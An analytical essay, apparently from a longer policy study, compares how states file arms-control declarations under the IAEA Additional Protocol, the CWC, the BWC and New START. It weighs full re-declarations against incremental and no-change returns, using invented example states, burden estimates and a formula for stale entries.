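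Satellite images help the IAEA check site declarations. Each declaration comes with a map showing the boundary and every building, and the IAEA asks for coordinates so that its staff can match the map to an image. In its 2016 guide, the IAEA advises states to describe anything within the boundary that is visible from above, even a piece of ground where equipment is stored, as well as underground structures. Comparing the image with the latest map should reveal a demolished visitor centre or an undeclared new building, but it will not reveal a change of use inside an existing building, like the one in RA-18.

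The IAEA can ask an importing state to confirm what the exporter declared, and the importer should reply within 60 days. For example, Ruritania confirms that 24 control rods have arrived at its power station. The check begins with a declared export, so an exporter's false nil return would not trigger it.

Inspectors can also visit sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site for an inspection and want to see another building there. However, they do not check a state's declarations entry by entry. In his letter sending the American version of the protocol to the president, Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, wrote that the IAEA "is precluded from mechanistically or systematically verifying the declarations". He presented this limit as part of a balance between improving safeguards and avoiding undue interference with legitimate work. The letter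 opens the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

An unchanged entry may go for years without a visit, and a "No Change" gives the IAEA no new text to compare. Its staff have to check the old entries against images, trade data and what inspectors happen to see. These checks are limited for the United States because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it may leave out activities of direct national security significance, and the IAEA accepts that it will.

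### Where states go wrong

The IAEA reports that research causes the most confusion. States have to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from making reactor fuel to treating the waste) but not basic science. For borderline cases, the IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes. Measuring the speed of a chemical reaction in order to design a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel must be declared, but similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope does not have to be.

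The line between research that is declarable and research that is not is awkward in other areas too. Research on preventing a reactor accident is declarable, but research on improved maintenance or the health effects of low-level radiation is not. In 2016 the IAEA advised declaring a project if in doubt. US laboratories have built an online tool, the AP Declaration Helper, that takes officials through yes-or-no questions. Kovacic and colleagues recommend that officials keep a record when they decide that an activity is not declarable, because the IAEA may ask about it later and next year's official will not have to work it out again.

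Buildings cause trouble because people disagree about what counts as one. A pump house counts, as does a tent that stays up for about a year, but a tent put up and taken down within the year does not. Research centres with many tenants are harder still, because the state has a change to report whenever one private company replaces another in an office block on the site. The IAEA lets states avoid this by using a general entry such as "leased office space" and naming the property manager as a permanent contact. Such an entry is much less likely to become outdated, but only because it contains less information, and the authority must make sure that the manager will let inspectors in.

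Some exporters declare goods that are not on the list, to be safe, and the national authority then has to remove them before filing. The IAEA advises authorities to check what they receive before forwarding it and to send feedback to institutions that made errors. One authority also asks everyone who declared something the year before whether they know of other institutions that should declare. Asking only for changes to last year's entries would miss those institutions.

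States can send corrections and additions at any time without waiting for the May deadline, and in 2016 the IAEA recommended sending them immediately. If an official discovers in June that a building was demolished two years ago, one new entry with the correct reference will remove it from the state's current declaration eleven months before the next deadline.

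## Full re-declaration and the physical count behind it

Like the IAEA, the OPCW takes silence about an ordinary chemical plant to mean that nothing has changed. Some governments misunderstood this rule, and inspectors travelled to plants that no longer belonged on the inspection list. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) explains that when a plant closed or cut its output, some officials left it out of the yearly update, thinking that this would remove it from the list. OPCW staff took the omission to mean no change and kept the plant on the list. In other cases, the plant had never told the government about the change.

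In 2007 the chairman of the members' annual conference, who was leading talks on industry inspections, asked OPCW staff to review how states declared these plants (OPCW 2008). In June 2008 the staff recommended that states resubmit the whole list every year, and most states agreed. States now replace an average of 99 per cent of the entries each year, and the OPCW reports fewer unnecessary inspections caused by late updates. Avoiding these inspections saves inspectors' time, since the 118 inspections of ordinary plants recorded in the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2007* (2009) took 1,577 inspector days, or about 13 each.

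The treaty itself still requires only an update, so full re-declaration of ordinary plants is a habit that states have adopted on advice.

### What a state files again

A site belongs in the return if, in the previous year, it made more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists of chemicals of concern. It also belongs there if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine that year. The treaty's Verification Annex requires the state to give the site's name, owner, address and main activities, and the approximate number of plants there. The state reports total output only as a range: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes.

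The OPCW asks states that send a full list to say in the covering letter that the list replaces all earlier ones. Without that statement, OPCW staff treat each form as an update. They add any site not already listed, replace the entry for any site that is, and keep every other site on the list unless the state asks them to remove it. If two states sent identical forms but only one included the statement, a site missing from the forms would come off that state's list but remain open to inspection in the other state.

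The treaty requires a new entry every year for plants that handle the listed chemicals. If a plant is missing, OPCW staff still cannot tell whether its output fell below the reporting threshold or an official forgot the form. The OPCW therefore recommends that states name the plants that have dropped out, and it has a code for "below the declaration threshold". Readers can assume that anything missing from a full list is gone only if they trust the state to have left nothing out by mistake.

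The same doubt arises when a whole country files nothing. The CWC does not require nil returns, although some states send them. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) records that staff asked eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but filed nothing for 2023 whether those activities were still declarable.

Late returns also leave gaps. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 69 states with something to declare filed on time for 2024 and another 21 filed after the deadline, so a list compiled on deadline day would have missed more than a fifth of the eventual total. For 2025, 66 met the deadline of 31 March 2026.

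None of this obliges anyone to visit a plant. Because output is declared in ranges, a list that an official copied from the previous year is especially hard to tell from one based on new information. If a site's output rises from 1,500 tonnes to 9,000, its entry stays the same, so identical text in successive years is often correct. But plants that handle the listed chemicals must report quantities to three significant figures, so a reader who saw 7.80 tonnes two years running would have some reason to ask whether anybody had measured it.

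### A full return made from "no changes" certificates

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department collects the information from firms. Its regulation on ordinary plants, *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)*, lets each firm either complete the full form by 28 February or file a No Changes Authorization Form if nothing in its previous return has changed apart from the dates and the name of the person certifying it. BIS then declares the site to the OPCW using the data in the last full form the firm submitted.

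Take an invented plant, the Harlan works, which made 4,000 tonnes of organic chemicals in 2022 at three plants on one site. Harlan's paperwork looks like this:

| Firm's filing to BIS | What the firm files | What the US return can contain |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Full form for 2022 | Three plants, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |
| February 2024 | No-changes form | Three plants, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |
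| February 2025 | No-changes form | Three plants, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |
| February 2026 | No-changes form | Three plants, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |

The 2026 return has a complete entry for Harlan, but all the information in it dates from early 2023. Suppose the firm closed two of the plants at the end of 2024, output fell to 150 tonnes in 2025, and the manager who signed the latest form did not know about either change. Harlan would no longer belong on the list, but the OPCW would still receive a full entry for it and might choose it for inspection. The 2008 recommendation was supposed to prevent this error, but the error would have recurred a level down, between the firm and its own government, where the OPCW cannot see it.

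The regulation should prevent this. A firm must send BIS an amended return within 15 days if its output range or number of plants changes, and within 30 days if its name, owner or contact details change. If an inspection finds a mistake, the firm has 45 days to correct it after BIS tells it in writing what is needed. Minor typing errors can wait until the next return, which saves BIS from processing many spurious changes. But these duties depend on somebody at the firm noticing the change, and Harlan's manager did not.

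A full form makes a physical check more likely, because someone has to write down the number of plants again and may ask whether it is still correct. It does not prove that anyone checked. On the BIS certification form, the responsible official states that he or she has reviewed the attached documents and that the information is true and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief", which an official can honestly sign without visiting the plants.

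The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority (2025) collects the data by sending firms a legal notice, and a firm that fails to return the completed form on time without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Knowingly giving false information is also an offence, but this would not apply to a manager who copied last year's figures in good faith. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes an older arrangement, in which it declares ordinary plants once and then reports any changes each year.

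It is therefore hard to judge accuracy from the 99 per cent figure, which measures how many entries states send again. An unknown share of those entries rests on certificates like Harlan's. States could show which entries these are by adding a column for the year the firm last supplied the data in full, like the "year of last declaration" column on the BWC cover page.

OPCW inspectors independently check declarations, but they visit few ordinary plants. In 2008 they visited 118, or 2.6 per cent of those open to inspection (OPCW 2010). At that rate, an average plant would wait about 38 years for an inspection. They visited 25 per cent of the inspectable sites handling chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists, and 7 per cent of those handling chemicals on the third, which contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities.

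Inspections turn up mistakes that refiling would not have corrected. Some firms report that they "produce" a pesticide when they only buy the active ingredient and mix it for sale, which the treaty does not count as production. Because the entries contain so little detail, the OPCW usually discovers this only when its inspectors arrive. Such misreadings account for a large proportion of unnecessary inspections, and a state could repeat one in every annual list for decades.

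### Counting nuclear material

Governments with basic safeguards agreements with the IAEA must tie their lists to a physical count. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement divides nuclear facilities into *material balance areas*, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and count what is inside. A zone is often a whole plant or a large part of one.

The operator keeps a running record of the material in each area. When material arrives, leaves or is used up, the state reports the change to the IAEA in a monthly incremental update, due within 30 days of the end of that month. A shipment on 12 November must therefore be reported by 30 December.

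The operator also takes a *physical inventory*, typically about once a year. At a plant that handles uranium powder, workers may stop production, clean out the equipment, weigh the contents of each container and check its tag. Within 30 days of the count, the state sends the IAEA a list of every batch the workers found and a calculation that compares the count with the book. Inspectors usually check the count by comparing tags with the list and measuring a random sample of the containers.

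The calculation is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- MUF is the *material unaccounted for*, the amount by which the book exceeds the count.
- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, which comes from the previous count.
- X is the total of all reported increases since then, such as deliveries.
- Y is the total of all reported decreases, such as shipments and measured waste.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period, which comes from the new count.

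The part in brackets is the *book inventory*, the amount that should be there if the last count was right and the operator has reported every change since. A positive MUF means there is less material in the plant than the book inventory, and a negative MUF means there is more.

Suppose Arvenia has a plant that makes fuel for power reactors. At the end of 2024 its workers counted 5,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. During 2025 the plant reported deliveries of 1,200 and 900 kilograms, fuel shipments of 1,800 kilograms, and 20 kilograms of waste. At the end of 2025 the workers counted again and found 5,128 kilograms.

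| Quantity (kg) | As first reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| PB, count at the end of 2024 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| X, increases | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Y, decreases | 1,820 | 1,970 |
| Book inventory, PB + X − Y | 5,280 | 5,130 |
| PE, count at the end of 2025 | 5,128 | 5,128 |
| MUF | 152 | 2 |

No plant can weigh tonnes of powder perfectly, so a small MUF is normal. If the measurement errors at this plant have a combined standard deviation of 5 kilograms, a difference of 152 kilograms is about thirty times that, and measurement error is a poor explanation for it.

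The operator can see from the total that something is wrong, but not where. The batch list shows that six 25-kilogram drums are in the book but not in the building. The operator searches the transport papers and finds that the drums left for a research institute on 12 November and that nobody reported the shipment. Once the operator adds the missing 150 kilograms to Y, the difference falls to 2 kilograms, well within the measurement error.

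The list can also reveal errors that don't show up in the total. If the plant had also forgotten to report a delivery of 150 kilograms, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and MUF would have been 2 kilograms from the start. A drum-by-drum comparison would still have shown six missing drums and several unexpected ones.

The formula also shows why an uncounted list is worthless as a correction. Suppose the plant skips the count and fills in PE from its own book. PE is then the same as PB + X − Y, so

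MUF = (PB + X − Y) − (PB + X − Y) = 0

and it will be zero every year, however many drums have left. Copying forward turns the check into a sum that cannot come out wrong. At a powder plant, a run of exact zeros should make an inspector suspicious, since real scales produce small differences. At a power reactor a zero is the normal result, because workers count whole fuel assemblies and do not have to weigh anything.

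After a physical count, PE becomes the PB of the next period. Arvenia's plant starts 2026 from the 5,128 kilograms that its workers found, so the error in the old book figure cannot distort later balances, though the operator still has to explain the missing drums. By contrast, a CWC entry that a firm carries over with a no-changes form keeps its old figures until somebody checks them.

The balance covers only material inside the area, so uranium in a warehouse that Arvenia never declared would not affect it, just as the Fenwick laboratory did not affect Arvenia's returns.

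### New START's database and notifications

The United States and Russia used a similar arrangement for their long-range nuclear weapons under New START, a treaty that took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each government sent its returns directly to the other, not through an international body.

Each side supplied a full database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, arranged by base, and replaced it every six months with figures as of 1 March and 1 September. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier.

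Between database exchanges, the two governments sent each other notifications, mostly within five days of a change such as a missile moving from one base to another. Some events required advance notice. Each side told the other 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, which gave the other side time to watch. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or roughly six a day since the treaty began.

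Each government compiled the database from its own records, and the other tested it by inspection. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors reached such a base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there was carrying. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front section so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Few missiles were checked this way, but a false list would have been risky because the hosts had to give a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick.

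Each part of the system stopped at a different time:

| Date | What stopped |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspections, because of the pandemic. They never resumed. |
| February 2023 | Russia's databases and notifications, when it suspended its participation |
| March 2023 | The American database, which Washington withheld in response |
| June 2023 | American notifications about the status and location of its missiles and launchers |
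| 5 February 2026 | The treaty itself, including its limits and the duty to report |

President Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving warning of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States rejected the suspension as legally invalid. It still published totals for its own forces in May 2023, but these did not give the locations of individual missiles.

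The last databases that both sides exchanged described their forces on 1 September 2022, when the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549. Notifications kept them up to date for a few more months. After that, a lack of notifications no longer meant that nothing had moved, and each government had to rely on satellites and its other intelligence. By the time the treaty expired, the last complete lists were 41 months old. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, and the two presidents had used it in 2021, so they could not have revived the exchange by extending the treaty again.

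### Frequent changes and a periodic full list

Under both nuclear accounting and New START, each state reports changes soon after they happen and sends a complete list at longer intervals, and someone checks that list against the physical items. The CWC has parts of the same design, most clearly for plants that handle the listed chemicals. These plants declare their past activities and plans every year, and must also report any additional planned activity at least five days before it starts.

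| Regime | Reports of changes | Complete list | Check against the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, ordinary plants | Voluntary between annual returns | Every year, by practice | Firms' own records; inspectors reached 2.6 per cent of sites in 2008 |
| CWC, plants handling the second list of chemicals | Five days before additional planned activities | Every year, with quantities | Firms' own records; inspectors reached 25 per cent of sites in 2008 |
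| Nuclear material accounting | Monthly | After each physical inventory | The operator counts everything and the IAEA tests a sample |
| New START, until 2023 | Mostly within five days | Every six months | Each side's own records; up to 18 inspections a year by the other |

Notifications keep the reader's information current, but a reader cannot notice a notification that never arrives. The reader can detect the omission from the full list by working out in advance what that list should contain. The calculation is the same as for uranium, except that it counts missiles or drums instead of kilograms. The reader takes the last list, adds the reported arrivals, subtracts the reported departures and compares the result with the new list.

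If a missile base had 50 missiles in March and reported four arrivals and six departures by September, its September list should contain 48. If it contains 47, either somebody failed to report a departure or one of the lists is wrong, and the missiles' identifiers will show which one to ask about.

The comparison works only if the people who draw up the new list do not simply update the old one from the notifications. If they do, the September database will always show 48 missiles, even when there are 47 in the silos and sheds. A government that wants a meaningful comparison needs a fresh count on the base, or at least a list from the people who look after the missiles rather than from the office that sends the notifications. The same applies to a chemical plant, where the number in the return should come from the production floor.

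Combining the two also makes the silence rule safer. Under the Additional Protocol, an entry that nobody mentions can stay in force indefinitely. In nuclear accounting, a drum that nobody mentions is presumed still there only until the next count, when it must either appear on the list or be explained. The remaining room for error between counts depends on how long the interval is and how often people fail to report changes.

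A mismatch is useful only if someone has the job of pursuing it. The IAEA can ask a state to explain an MUF and to amend its reports. New START had a joint commission in which the two governments could raise discrepancies. If an error or gap in a CWC declaration leaves the OPCW unable to tell whether a plant is open to inspection, the OPCW asks the state to clarify and sends a reminder after 60 days. If the state has still not replied after 90 days, the OPCW informs its Executive Council, the group of member states that oversees its work.

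## What each kind of return costs the state and its readers

Governments usually shorten their returns to save work. BIS created its "No Changes" form to reduce the burden on chemical plants whose activities had stayed the same, according to the 2016 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. How much a shorter form saves depends on which steps take the most work. The state has to find out what its laboratories or factories are doing, write the answers down, and clear the text with every ministry concerned, and then somebody has to read the return.

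| Cost | Full re-declaration | Incremental update | No-change statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Ask every site | Ask every site | Ask every site |
| Writing | Every entry | Changed entries | One sentence or tick |
| Clearing | The whole text, most of it approved before | The new text | The sentence |
| Reading | One document | The update and the returns it builds on | The statement and the return it refers to |

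The first row is the same for all three because a state cannot know that nothing has changed until it asks. When Arvenia wanted to file "no change" for 2024, its ministry needed answers from all five laboratories. If Elm had not replied, the ministry would have known only that nothing had changed at the other four. It could avoid sending reminders by telling laboratories that it will treat silence as "no change", but then it could not distinguish a laboratory where nothing had changed from one that had not read the request.

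### Four months of asking and checking

The U.S. Department of State describes its procedure for preparing the American return under the BWC, which is due in April. In early December it writes to departments, agencies, universities and private institutions to request data, which they collect until the end of February. In early March the State Department assembles the answers into one draft, in late March the other departments review the whole draft, and in early April the United States files it.

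Collection takes about three of those four months. The State Department sends the December letter before anyone in Washington knows whether anything has changed, so it would have to send the letter even if the return turned out to be a single page of ticked boxes. The no-change option could shorten the work in March, when officials edit and review the text. That work can be heavy, since the American return was nearly 300 pages long when the United States wrote *Confidence Building Measures* (2012) for a BWC meeting.

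The State Department cut the editing in a different way, by collecting answers online. Until 2010 it gathered them by email in Word documents, and staff spent a lot of time correcting typing errors and making formats and terms consistent. In the online system, first used for the return covering 2010, contributors type their own entries and their agencies approve them. The department says the system takes less time and produces a better return, but it gives no figures.

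Smaller governments have the same difficulty with less staff. In late 2024 the UN unit polled officials who prepare BWC returns at a workshop in Geneva, and about 60 of the roughly 90 participants answered. The head of the unit later told BWC members that a third had spent more than two weeks on the return and another fifth had spent two weeks (United Nations, 2025, automatic transcript). He added that in many countries the official has no legal power to make other institutions answer. A shorter form does not speed up replies from those institutions, such as the agriculture ministry.

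### What the American hour estimates show

US agencies must estimate how long their forms take the public to complete, so there are official figures for both kinds of return. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that an ordinary chemical plant needs 5.3 hours to complete the full annual form and 5.1 hours to complete the "No Changes" form. The 12-minute difference is the time saved by typing one page instead of three, because the department assumed that collecting the supporting documents takes just as long either way.

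The same reasoning works for any list of sites. Let *N* be the number of sites, *a* the hours needed to establish the facts at each, *w* the extra hours needed to write an entry out in full, and *c* the number of sites where something changed. Then the three returns cost roughly:

- full re-declaration: *N*(*a* + *w*)
- incremental update: *Na* + *cw*
- no-change statement: *Na*

With *a* at 5.1 and *w* at 0.2, a no-change statement saves less than 4 per cent of the cost of a full re-declaration, however many sites there are.

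These numbers are weak evidence. They come from a field test with nine companies before the rules took effect, and only four of them supplied times for ordinary plants. The 2016 statement repeats the 5.3 and 5.1 hours, although it also says that online filing had considerably reduced the burden by then. The estimated saving also depends on the method. For the longer declarations on some listed chemicals, the department assumed that time rises with length, at 1.325 hours a page. Applying that rule to the one-page "No Changes" form would have given a saving of about four hours. The assumption the department used for that form is more plausible, because a plant has to look up its output before it can say that the output is still in the same range.

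Firms' choice of form also suggests that the "No Changes" form saves them little. The department counted 129 "No Changes" forms and 363 full ones in 2025, so about a quarter of these filings used the short form, the same share as in the 2016 statement. Many more firms probably qualified, because the output ranges are so wide, but the department does not publish how many did.

The 129 short forms saved firms a total of about 26 hours, worth roughly $1,460 at the department's hourly rate. An average inspection cost the firm $11,928 and the government another $24,731, so one needless inspection of a plant like the Harlan works would cancel about 25 years of savings. Inspections of ordinary plants are shorter than average, but even one that cost a third as much would cancel eight years of savings.

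Eleven nuclear sites and 63 other locations reported under the Additional Protocol for 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135* (2023) puts the total work at 920 hours. The bureau offers firms a "No Changes Report" but has no time estimate for it. It says the hours for sites fell significantly after the first year because the initial reports needed few changes.

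The form for describing a building accounts for 444 of the 920 hours, at six hours for each of 74 forms. The six-hour figure looks like a copying error. The two sites that timed the building form reported 180 and 132 minutes, an average of 2.6 hours. Six hours is the average for the research form, which is in the same row of the table for other locations. At 2.6 hours each, the building forms would take about 192 hours and the total would fall to roughly 670.

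Updates save more time here than at chemical plants. If each of the eleven sites had 26 buildings, like Ruritania's research centre, a full re-declaration would need 286 building forms. At 2.6 hours each, they would take about 740 hours, against 192 for the 74 forms that the sites filed. The real gap would be smaller, because copying last year's description of an unchanged building takes less than 2.6 hours. But a site manager can often tell from memory which buildings have changed, while a chemical firm has to add up a year's production to find out what has changed. Reporting only changes saves the most time when changes are easy to notice and entries are long.

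The United Kingdom applied a similar idea to companies in June 2016, when a "confirmation statement" replaced the annual return. A company now checks what the public register already holds about it, files any changes and confirms that the rest is right. Checking properly takes as much work as before. The registrar had little power to question what companies filed until Parliament strengthened its powers in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. This was also true under the old annual return, so the change of form does not explain inaccurate entries in the register.

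Less is known about how much work it takes to clear a return. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) described an Additional Protocol process in which firms sent paper reports by fax, courier or post, and bureau staff processed them by hand and drafted a declaration for other agencies to approve. A full re-declaration gives those agencies the whole text to reconsider each year, including passages they approved long ago. Any rewording they ask for would look to the IAEA like a change.

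### Whether the 1991 box brought in more returns

BWC members introduced "Nothing new to declare" to encourage more states to file, which makes participation the natural test of whether it reduced the burden enough to matter. The figures up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, and the later ones from Shearer and colleagues and the 2025 briefing:

| Years | Returns in each year | Changes to the system |
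|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 | First exchange in 1987 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 | "Nothing new to declare" and three new measures apply from 1992 |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 | |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 | |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 | UN unit sends reminders and accepts electronic returns |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 | Revised forms |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 | Electronic platform |
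| 2023–2025 | 104, 113, 102 by mid-August | More training; new platform in 2024 |

The number of returns jumped before states could use the "nothing new to declare" box. States filed 43 returns in 1991, when returns were due in April and members did not agree on the box until September. In 1992, the first year states could use it, they filed one fewer. The rise in the average, from about 26 returns a year in 1987–1991 to about 42 in 1992–2003, therefore doesn't show that the box increased filing.

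Part of the 1991 jump occurs because the unit's table evidently credits a former country's return to each of its successors. The table has separate 1991 entries for Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, North Macedonia, Serbia and Slovenia, although Yugoslavia had not yet broken up when returns were due. It also has entries for the Czech Republic and Slovakia from 1987, six years before they became separate countries. If each former country is counted once, there were about 28 returns in 1990, 38 in 1991 and 37 in 1992, so the jump is smaller but still comes before the box.

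Apart from the Yugoslav republics, twelve states that filed in 1991 had no earlier entry in the table. Seven of them, including Brazil and Turkey, filed nothing in 1992, when ticking a few boxes might have been enough.

The flat total does not show that the box had no effect. In the month the box was introduced, members added three new measures and asked for a description of biological defence programmes, so the forms became longer just as states gained a way to skip some of them. The conference also urged every member to take part in future exchanges. Some governments may have filed in 1991 because the conference was approaching, and then lost interest. The total could have stayed flat because the box kept some states in the system that the longer forms would otherwise have driven out.

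A better test would be to take the states that filed irregularly before 1992 and count how many of their later returns consist entirely of ticks. Any government with access to the UN platform could do this. If the box encouraged these states to file, there should be many such returns.

The later growth probably has other causes. Participation fell to 35 members in 2003, when the box was already in place, and then rose. This rise began before members created the UN unit in 2006 and continued after the unit began sending reminders three months before each deadline. In 2021, for the first time, at least half of the members filed returns. The unit attributes the recent record numbers to its outreach and to greater interest among members. Since 2022 it has held 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states. The number of members that have never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by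 August 2025.

The head of the unit also said that the first return is the hardest, and a state filing for the first time cannot tick "Nothing new to declare". Training and step-by-step filing help with that first return. The burden of filing does not fully explain low participation. Shearer and colleagues think disagreement over whether members have to file at all has probably also kept the numbers down.

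### What readers pay

As with Arvenia's laboratories, a full list suits readers who want to know what a state has now, while an incremental update suits those who want to know what changed last year.

Suppose that a state's baseline has *N* entries and each of its next *n* yearly updates has *c* entries. To find the current position, a reader of updates has to go through *N* + *nc* entries, and a reader of full lists only *N*. To find last year's changes, the first reads *c* entries, and the second has to compare two lists, or 2*N* entries. Ruritania had 75 entries in its baseline and 16 in its first update. If its total stays the same, every later update is the same size and a reader takes a minute over each entry, the position ten years after the baseline is:

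| Task | From updates | From full lists |
|---|---|---|
| Find one state's current position | 235 entries in 11 returns | 75 entries in 1 return |
| Find one state's latest changes | 16 entries in 1 return | 150 entries in 2 returns |
| Find the current position of 100 such states | 392 hours | 125 hours |
| Find the latest changes in 100 such states | 27 hours | 250 hours |

The minute per entry is a guess, but a different figure would not change the ratios. The comparison assumes a reader who has no list from earlier years. IAEA staff can keep a running list for each country and amend it every May, so they need to read only the 16 new entries. Diplomats who open another country's BWC return once every few years have no such list and must read the whole chain of returns.

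The total time spent also depends on the number of readers. Under the CWC and the Additional Protocol, one international staff does most of the reading for all members, while under the BWC each government reads for itself. If a no-change statement saves the writer 12 minutes but each reader spends five minutes finding the earlier return, it loses time overall once there are three readers.

Many BWC returns may have fewer than three readers. In the 2024 poll, 29 per cent of the officials said they never looked at other states' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever, 34 per cent sometimes and 7 per cent regularly. These officials prepare their states' returns, so others in their governments may read more. The United States argued in its 2012 paper that if nobody reads the returns, even universal filing would be a "hollow, ceremonial accomplishment". It proposed better electronic filing and more translation.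 The poll did not ask why officials read so little, so making the returns easier to read might or might not change their habits. But 77 per cent of those who answered saw value in members discussing the returns with each other.

Software removes most of the difference in effort between the two formats. A program can apply 160 updated entries to a baseline, or compare two lists of 75, in well under a second. It can also show readers the full current list when the state has filed only its changes, so the state can save itself typing without making readers search. But each entry needs a stable identifier, or the program will report spurious changes that a person has to sort out.

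The BWC's Implementation Support Unit says that the more than 2,300 returns on the UN platform vary too much in format and language for it to compile more than the most basic statistics. By mid-August 2025, states had filed 30 of that year's 102 returns through the platform, and most of the rest arrived by email, usually as PDFs.

The Commerce Department estimates that it spends about $424,000 a year handling chemical declarations, or roughly $630 for each of the 675 filings it received. In 2016 the estimate was $1.2 million, or about $1,630 a filing, when the department had six full-time staff on the work instead of three and also paid contractors. It does not say whether a "No Changes" form is cheaper to process than a full one. For the Additional Protocol, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates the government's annual cost at nearly $1.1 million, including $800,000 to maintain and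 support the computer system. The total comes to almost $15,000 for each of the 74 sites and locations that reported, most of which spent only a few hours on their forms.

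## How errors build up between full counts

Each return repeats the errors in the previous one unless someone looks for them. If Arvenia's ministry never hears that the Cedar laboratory closed in 2025, the record will still be wrong in 2030, even if the ministry files a return every year.

Incremental updates mostly produce stale entries, because officials report only the changes they hear about. Full re-declarations produce more spurious changes, because someone has to write out every entry. Writing out Cedar's entry also gives the official a reason to ask whether Cedar is still open, but an official who copies last year's file won't ask.

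A reader can usually clear up a spurious change by comparing the two texts and writing to the government, which can confirm that Elm Institute and Elm Laboratory are the same place. A stale entry gives the reader no reason to write, because Cedar's line looks the same whether the laboratory is open or shut.

### A formula for stale entries

Start with a baseline in which every entry is right. Let *c* be the share of entries that change between one return and the next, and *u* the share of those changes that the state fails to report. A correct entry goes wrong only if it changes and nobody reports the change, which has a probability of *c* × *u*. It stays right with a probability of 1 − *cu*. An entry that is right after *n* returns must have come through *n* such intervals in a row, so:

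share of wrong entries after *n* returns = 1 − (1 − *cu*)^*n*

This example sets the rate of change, *c*, at 0.2 and the share of changes missed, *u*, at 0.1. Ruritania replaced 15 of its 75 baseline entries in its first update, so 0.2 is plausible for *c*. The value of *u* is a guess, because a treaty body learns about unreported changes only when somebody checks.

With these figures, 2 per cent of the correct entries go wrong between one return and the next. In a list of 1,000 entries, 78 are wrong after four returns (1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 per cent) and 183 after ten (18.3 per cent).

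If the state carries out a physical count after the fourth return and finds and corrects 90 per cent of the errors, the wrong share falls from 7.8 to 0.8 per cent, and then starts to climb again. If the state repeats the count every four returns, the share will never go much above 8.5 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, the state would have to count after every second return, because a third return without a count takes it to 5.9 per cent.

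A full re-declaration doesn't change this curve if the official copies entries from last year's file, because copying adds no information. An official who still hears about nine changes in ten, amends those entries and copies the rest will submit 1,000 entries instead of 180, but the same 78 will be wrong after four returns. If the official asks nobody and copies everything, *u* is 1 and 59 per cent of the entries are wrong after four returns.

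If somebody asks afresh at every site each year and ignores the old text, last year's mistakes do not affect this year's answers. If sites answer wrongly 3 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of the entries are wrong in the tenth return, as in the first. The incremental chain in the example has fewer errors than this in the first return but more from the second onwards.

### Where the assumptions fail

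The formula assumes that a stale entry stays wrong until the next full count, but a state that follows the IAEA's rule files a changed entry again in full, which can correct an older mistake. If Arvenia's Birch laboratory switches from plant diseases to insects and nobody reports it, the error may disappear two years later, when Birch moves to a new building and the official has to describe the whole laboratory again.

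If every reported change corrects the entry in this way, an entry is wrong only when its latest change went unreported. The share of wrong entries is then *u* × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*), where 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n* is the share of entries that have changed at least once. The share of wrong entries can therefore never exceed *u*, which is 10 per cent here.

| Returns since the baseline | No count | Counts after the 4th and 8th returns | No count, but each reported change repairs the entry |
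|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.8%, then 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 8.5%, then 0.8% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.8% | 8.9% |

Real lists probably fall somewhere between the two versions, depending on why the state missed the change. A laboratory that has closed will not change again, so no later report will correct its entry. If a laboratory has stopped answering the ministry's letters, the state will keep missing its changes. If an official overlooked an email, the next report may well correct the entry.

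The formula also gives every entry the same chance of changing, but most lists mix a few entries that change constantly with many that hardly ever do. If a fifth of the entries change every year and the rest never change, the average chance of change is still 0.2, but only that fifth can go stale. The share of wrong entries after ten returns is then 13.0 per cent instead of 18.3. After four returns, a list of 1,000 would contain about 69 stale entries, all of them among the 200 that change, so the state would only need to count those 200.

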